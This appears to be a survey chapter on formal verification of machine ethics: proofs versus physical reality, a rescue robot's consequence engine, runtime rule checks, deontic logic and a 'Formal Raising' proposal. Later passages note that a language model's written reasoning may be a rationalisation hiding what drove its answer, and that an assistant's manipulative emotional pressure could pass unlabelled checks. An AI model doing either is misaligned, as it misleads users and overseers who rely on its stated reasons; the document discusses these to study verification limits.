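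Physical tests can reveal errors that a proof about the reasoner cannot. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* describes a robot arm for catching space debris. Engineers wrote 20 requirements for it, such as choosing a good point to grasp and avoiding collisions. They used a program verifier and monitors that check requirements while the robot runs. The monitors detected faults the engineers had deliberately introduced. The requirements had seemed satisfactory in simulation, but tests on real hardware exposed physical limitations that the simulation had not shown.

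### Fetzer's objection and the conditional guarantee

In *Program verification* (1988), the philosopher James Fetzer argued that no proof about a program can guarantee what a physical machine will do when it runs the program. He was responding in part to Tony Hoare, a founder of program verification, who believed that all the consequences of running a program could in principle be "found out from the text of the program itself" by deduction, as quoted on William Rapaport's page *Can Programs Be Verified?* (2012). Fetzer replied that people can prove theorems about an algorithm because it is a logical structure, but a running program causes physical events, and people know what physical things do only from experience, which never gives certainty. He concluded that a completely reliable method of guaranteeing a program's performance is "not even a theoretical possibility".

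Ardis, Basili and colleagues (1989), in *Editorial Process Verification*, protested that researchers in the field had never promised an absolute guarantee. They had some support from Hoare, who also wrote that confidence in a fully verified computer would still be limited by "the reliability of the electronics". Fetzer answered that physical systems allow only relative verification, which, unlike absolute verification, is not conclusive. In *Some Issues Lying Beneath a Recent Exchange of Views* (1990), a post to an online forum, he accepted proofs as one method among several. He thought a proof alone might be enough for a video game, but not for a machine that gives radiation therapy.

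In *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*, the logician Jon Barwise (1989) accepted much of Fetzer's premise but rejected his pessimism, pointing out that all applied mathematics has this limitation. When an engineer calculates that a bridge will hold, her theorem is about a model of the bridge. If the model fits the real bridge closely enough, the conclusion holds for the bridge too. She can't prove that the model fits, but she can have very good evidence that it does.

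John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, made the condition more precise. McCarthy (1989), in *The Very Idea of Program Verification*, imagined a program that tells pilots when to land. One specification covers only the program's inputs, outputs and internal data, for example that it clears an aircraft to land only after receiving a report that the previous one has left the runway. Another specification is that the aircraft land safely. Call these $I$ and $P$, let $\psi_S$ describe the program, and let $W$ be a list of assumptions about the world. The engineer then needs two proofs:

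$$\vdash \psi_S \Rightarrow I, \qquad \vdash (W \land I) \Rightarrow P$$

In this example, $W$ includes the assumptions that the sensors locate the aircraft correctly, the radio works, pilots obey, and no aircraft is flying outside the system. If $W$ is true and the computer behaves as $\psi_S$ describes, the aircraft land safely. Most of the proofs about ethical reasoners concern only $I$. For instance, the smart home's safety property required an attempt to evacuate, but whether anyone gets out depends on $W$.

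A conditional guarantee is useful even though nobody can prove the condition. If two aircraft collide, investigators can check the assumptions in $W$ and whether the computer ran the verified program, without looking for a fault in the program's logic. *Trusting Computations* (2012) adds that unverified programs also depend on their environment, so verified programs keep their advantage.

Someone also has to trust the program that checks the proofs. *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability* (2016) quotes Fetzer's question, "How do we verify the verifiers?", which seems to lead to an endless series of checks. McCarthy answered that many people use the same verifier, which can justify extensive human inspection. He also thought a fault in it was unlikely to be one that makes it wrongly verify itself. His answer seems right for a small proof checker.

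The condition about the world is a more serious problem for ethical reasoners than the one about hardware. Barwise thought engineers already had good models of computers, but that modelling users' beliefs, desires and abilities was so hard that modelling the solar system would be "a piece of cake" by comparison. An ethical reasoner must predict what people will do and whether its own actions will harm them, so its $W$ contains many assumptions of the kind Barwise considered hardest to get right.

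### A robot, two humans and a hole

A 2015 study shows how a proof can be correct while the person it is meant to protect still comes to harm. It concerns a "consequence engine" that Alan Winfield and his colleagues had built for small wheeled robots called e-pucks. One e-puck tries to reach a target without falling into a hole. Other e-pucks play humans who walk towards the hole but turn aside if something gets in their way.

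The consequence engine simulates each action the robot could take. In the original design, an actor scores 0 if it is safe, 4 if it collides and 10 if it falls into the hole. If the human is equally safe whatever the robot does, the engine allows the ordinary safe actions. Otherwise it allows only the actions that are least bad for the human. The robot may therefore bump into a human (4) to stop him from falling (10).

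In experiments with one human, the robot saved him every time. With two, it saved at least one in about 58% of runs and both in 9%.

Dennis and colleagues rewrote the engine as a separate component in Java. It ranks actions by what happens to the humans first, and uses what happens to the robot only to choose among the actions that are best for the humans. They tested this component alone with four abstract actions. Each action could have any combination of four outcomes: the human in the hole, the robot in the hole, the human in a collision, and the robot in a collision. This makes 16 combinations for each action and 65,536 for all four actions together, and AJPF explored them all. Write $\textit{sel}(a)$ for "the engine selects $a$" and $H(a)$ for "the engine predicts that $a$ leaves the human in the hole". The main property is

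$$\Box\big(\textit{sel}(a_1) \land H(a_1) \to H(a_2) \land H(a_3) \land H(a_4)\big)$$

The engine selects an action that leaves the human in the hole only if it predicts the same result for every alternative. The team also proved that it sacrifices the robot only if each alternative would put the human in the hole, put the robot in the hole, or involve the human in a collision. Both are least-worst properties, and they hold in any surroundings.

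Before testing the engine alone, the team had put it into a simulated world, a grid of five squares by five with the hole in the centre. The robot and two humans start in a column along one side. At each step the robot can move to any square in a straight line, and each human has a 50% chance of moving towards the hole. AJPF proved that the robot always reaches its target, but the team could not prove that the humans never fall in. They proved a weaker property for each human $h$. In words, if the robot believes that $h$ is in danger and that it has a safe path to $h$, it will never believe that $h$ has fallen into the hole:

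$$\Box\big(B\,\textit{danger}(h) \land B\,\textit{path}(h) \to \Box\,\neg B\,\textit{fallen}(h)\big)$$

The team also exported the model to PRISM, a model checker that calculates probabilities. Human 1 never falls into the hole. Human 2 falls in with a probability of 0.71875.

This result is compatible with the proofs because of the robot's first move. Nobody has moved yet, so the robot doesn't believe that anyone is in danger, and it goes to the safe square nearest its target, in the far corner. When both humans later approach the hole together, the hole lies between the robot and human 2, so the robot has no safe path to him and the property doesn't require it to save him. The engine simulates only one action at a time, so it cannot predict that going to the corner will leave the robot unable to help. Dennis and colleagues note that the outcome would have been different if the robot had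 chosen at random among equally good squares.

The formula above follows the intended meaning. In the paper's own formula, the first $\Box$ covers only the beliefs about danger and the path, so the formula applies only to a robot that believes at every moment that the human is in danger and within reach. The robot never believes this at the start, so the printed formula would be true, and AJPF would confirm it, even if the robot ignored everyone.

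The figure of 0.71875 is also not an estimate for the real robots. In the grid, at least one human always survives, and both survive about 28% of the time. In the e-puck experiments, at least one survived 58% of the time, and both survived 9% of the time. Dennis and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the crude grid, in which the robot can cross the whole arena in one step, and partly to differences in how the humans behaved. The real e-pucks also ran a different program, which added up weighted scores for danger and distance. The proofs about the isolated engine would apply more widely than the results from the grid, but only to robots that run the Java version.

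### Encodings that change after the proof

A proof about one set of rules may not hold for the next set. People write Juno's changes of context in advance, so a model checker can try them all. But a machine that learns from its users may adopt rules that nobody wrote in advance.

Dennis and Fisher only sketch their proposal that such a machine recheck its rules against standard scenarios while running, but the smart home illustrates how this might work. Suppose the house chooses the action with the highest total utility, counting 10 for safety and −1 for having the lights on. Its residents keep switching lights off, so it gradually increases the penalty for lights. During a fire at night, lighting the way and evacuating people totals 10 minus the penalty, and doing nothing totals 0. Once the penalty exceeds 10, the house would leave people inside. If it checks each new penalty against the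 fire scenario before adopting it, it can reject a value that would have this result and warn the residents.

The check protects people only in the scenarios on the list. If helping a resident find her medicine in the dark is worth 3, the house stops lighting her way once the penalty exceeds 3, while the fire scenario still passes. More general properties would catch more faults but take longer to check. For the robot under Asimov's laws, each proof with three tasks took about three days, so a machine verifying such properties would need to keep its old rules until the check finished. Somebody must also decide who receives the warning, because the resident whose habits caused the change may dismiss it.

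Fetzer raised a similar problem in 1989 with the example of cruise missiles that could reprogram themselves on the way to their targets. His point was that engineers could verify the new programs only with a method that establishes correctness as the machine constructs them. Dennis and Fisher propose a limited version of such a method, which covers only rules that a program can read and scenarios that people have chosen.

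### Duties over time

The properties that a machine checks while it is running may concern a sequence of events, such as asking permission before sharing a patient's records. Deontic temporal logic can express these by adding operators for time, such as $G$ for "always", to the deontic operators $O$ for obligation and $F$ for prohibition. As *A Computational Ethical Framework for Financial Digital Phenotyping for Mental Health* (2026) explains, a prohibition is the same as an obligation not to do something, $F(\varphi) \equiv O(\neg\varphi)$. A bank might write

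$$G\big(\textit{refused}(x) \to O(\textit{explained}(x))\big)$$

to require that whenever its system refuses a loan to $x$, it must explain the refusal.

Priya and Rao proposed a logic of this kind in 2025 for verifying fairness, explainability and other ethical properties. Drechsler and Plump (2026) report in *Formal Raising* that Priya and Rao evaluated it with an automated theorem prover on a loan-prediction system and on COMPAS, a program that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend. Their work extends formal verification to systems that were not built as ethical reasoners. But a theorem prover needs premises about what such a system does, so its conclusions are only as reliable as those premises.

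The framework for financial data in mental health research also turns duties into constraints that a program can check. It covers data collection and model building, but not what happens after deployment.

### Formal Raising

Drechsler and Plump want to use formal rules throughout an AI system's development. Their October 2026 paper builds on "model raising", a proposal that language models should acquire values from the start of training instead of having them added afterwards. Drechsler and Plump would also write selected values as properties that a program can check.

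The system built so far is a small decision program in C. It receives a list of actions with yes-or-no labels, such as whether an action endangers life or involves a deliberate lie. Each ethical property has a priority, and some are hard rules. The program counts how many properties each action violates at each priority. To compare two actions, it finds the highest priority at which their counts differ and prefers the action with the lower count. If all the counts are equal, it reports that the rules do not settle the choice.

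In one example, an attacker asks where somebody is. Telling the truth would endanger a life, a violation with priority 100, and lying would violate truthfulness, which has priority 50. The program chooses to lie without needing an exception for lies that save lives, and it can still report the lie as a violation. The method also avoids the cycles that ETHAN's rule can produce when principles are equally serious, because it compares lists of counts the way a dictionary orders words.

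Hard rules are more troublesome. The program rejects any action that violates a hard rule if an alternative violates none, and in the printed table non-discrimination is a hard rule but protection of life is not. If the only action that endangers nobody uses a discriminatory criterion, the program will instead choose a fair action that puts someone's life at risk. Drechsler and Plump's own example of a hard rule weighs discrimination against a minor inconvenience, so this conflict does not arise in it. They present the table as an illustration, not as a universal ethics, but it is another case in which reasonable-looking rules produce a result that many people would reject.

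The rest of Formal Raising is still a proposal. Drechsler and Plump suggest turning the program's decisions into training examples, using undecided cases to find gaps in the rules, and adding properties about time, such as requiring authorisation before any dangerous action. They have not trained a model this way. They consider verifying the internal workings of an arbitrary language model unrealistic at present, and would instead verify limited parts, such as its use of tools and memory.

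They also accept that their guarantees depend on the labels. An assistant may use misleading emotional pressure to steer a user towards a decision. If the software that supplies the labels doesn't label this as manipulation, the C program will compare the actions correctly and may still approve the manipulation. The proposal therefore leaves another part of the system to turn a real situation into accurate beliefs.

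### When a language model writes the reasons or the rules

An explicit reasoner's trace records the computation that produced the decision. A language model can also write out reasons before it answers, but its answer may depend on something in the question that those reasons never mention. A tester can change or delete some of the written steps and see whether the answer changes. If it does not, the model probably did not need those steps to reach it. Even if it does change, the answer may not follow from the steps by the rules of any ethical theory.

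People also invent reasons for judgements they have already made. Yamakawa, Slavkovik and colleagues (2026) report in *Preface for The Machine Ethics Workshop* that a panel of researchers discussed such rationalisation in both human moral judgement and the written reasoning of language models. A checker can find faults in a model's written argument, but because the argument may be a rationalisation, a faultless one is weak evidence about how the model reached its answer.

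An engineer can avoid this problem by having the language model write formal rules and a solver apply them. The solver's trace then shows how the decision follows from the rules, but the model may have mistranslated people's wishes. Drechsler and Plump propose a similar method in which a model turns policy documents into formal properties, a program checks these for faults such as contradictions, and human experts approve the result.

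Those automatic checks can miss a simple mistake. Suppose a hospital's policy is that a robot may open the medicine cabinet only if a nurse is present. The correct rule is

$$\textit{open} \to \textit{nurse}$$

If the model writes $\textit{nurse} \to \textit{open}$ instead, the rule is well formed and contradicts nothing. But it requires the robot to open the cabinet whenever a nurse is present, and allows it to do so when none is. An expert may notice the reversed arrow, although the participants in Siu and colleagues' experiment often approved faulty rules. A scenario in which no nurse is present and the cabinet must stay shut would expose the mistake.

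Small error rates also compound as the number of rules grows. If a model translated each rule correctly 98% of the time and its errors were independent, it would translate a set of 50 rules without error only about 36% of the time.

Work on ordinary software raises the same issues. *SWE-Proof* (2026) examines whether language models can fix real faults in programs and supply machine-checked proofs that the fixes work. To conclude from such a proof that a fix solves the problem, one must assume that the axioms are sound and that the code people run matches the code in the proof. The researchers support these assumptions by running the code, testing it with many generated inputs and having auditors look for errors. A panel of language models audits the specifications, and the paper treats its verdicts as evidence, not proof.

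An ethical encoding needs at least the same care, and its auditors have a harder job because they must judge whether a formula captures what people mean by words like "harm" or "consent". Engineers could also use a language model to write the test scenarios, but if the same model writes the rules, both may contain the same misreading of the policy, and the faulty rules will pass.
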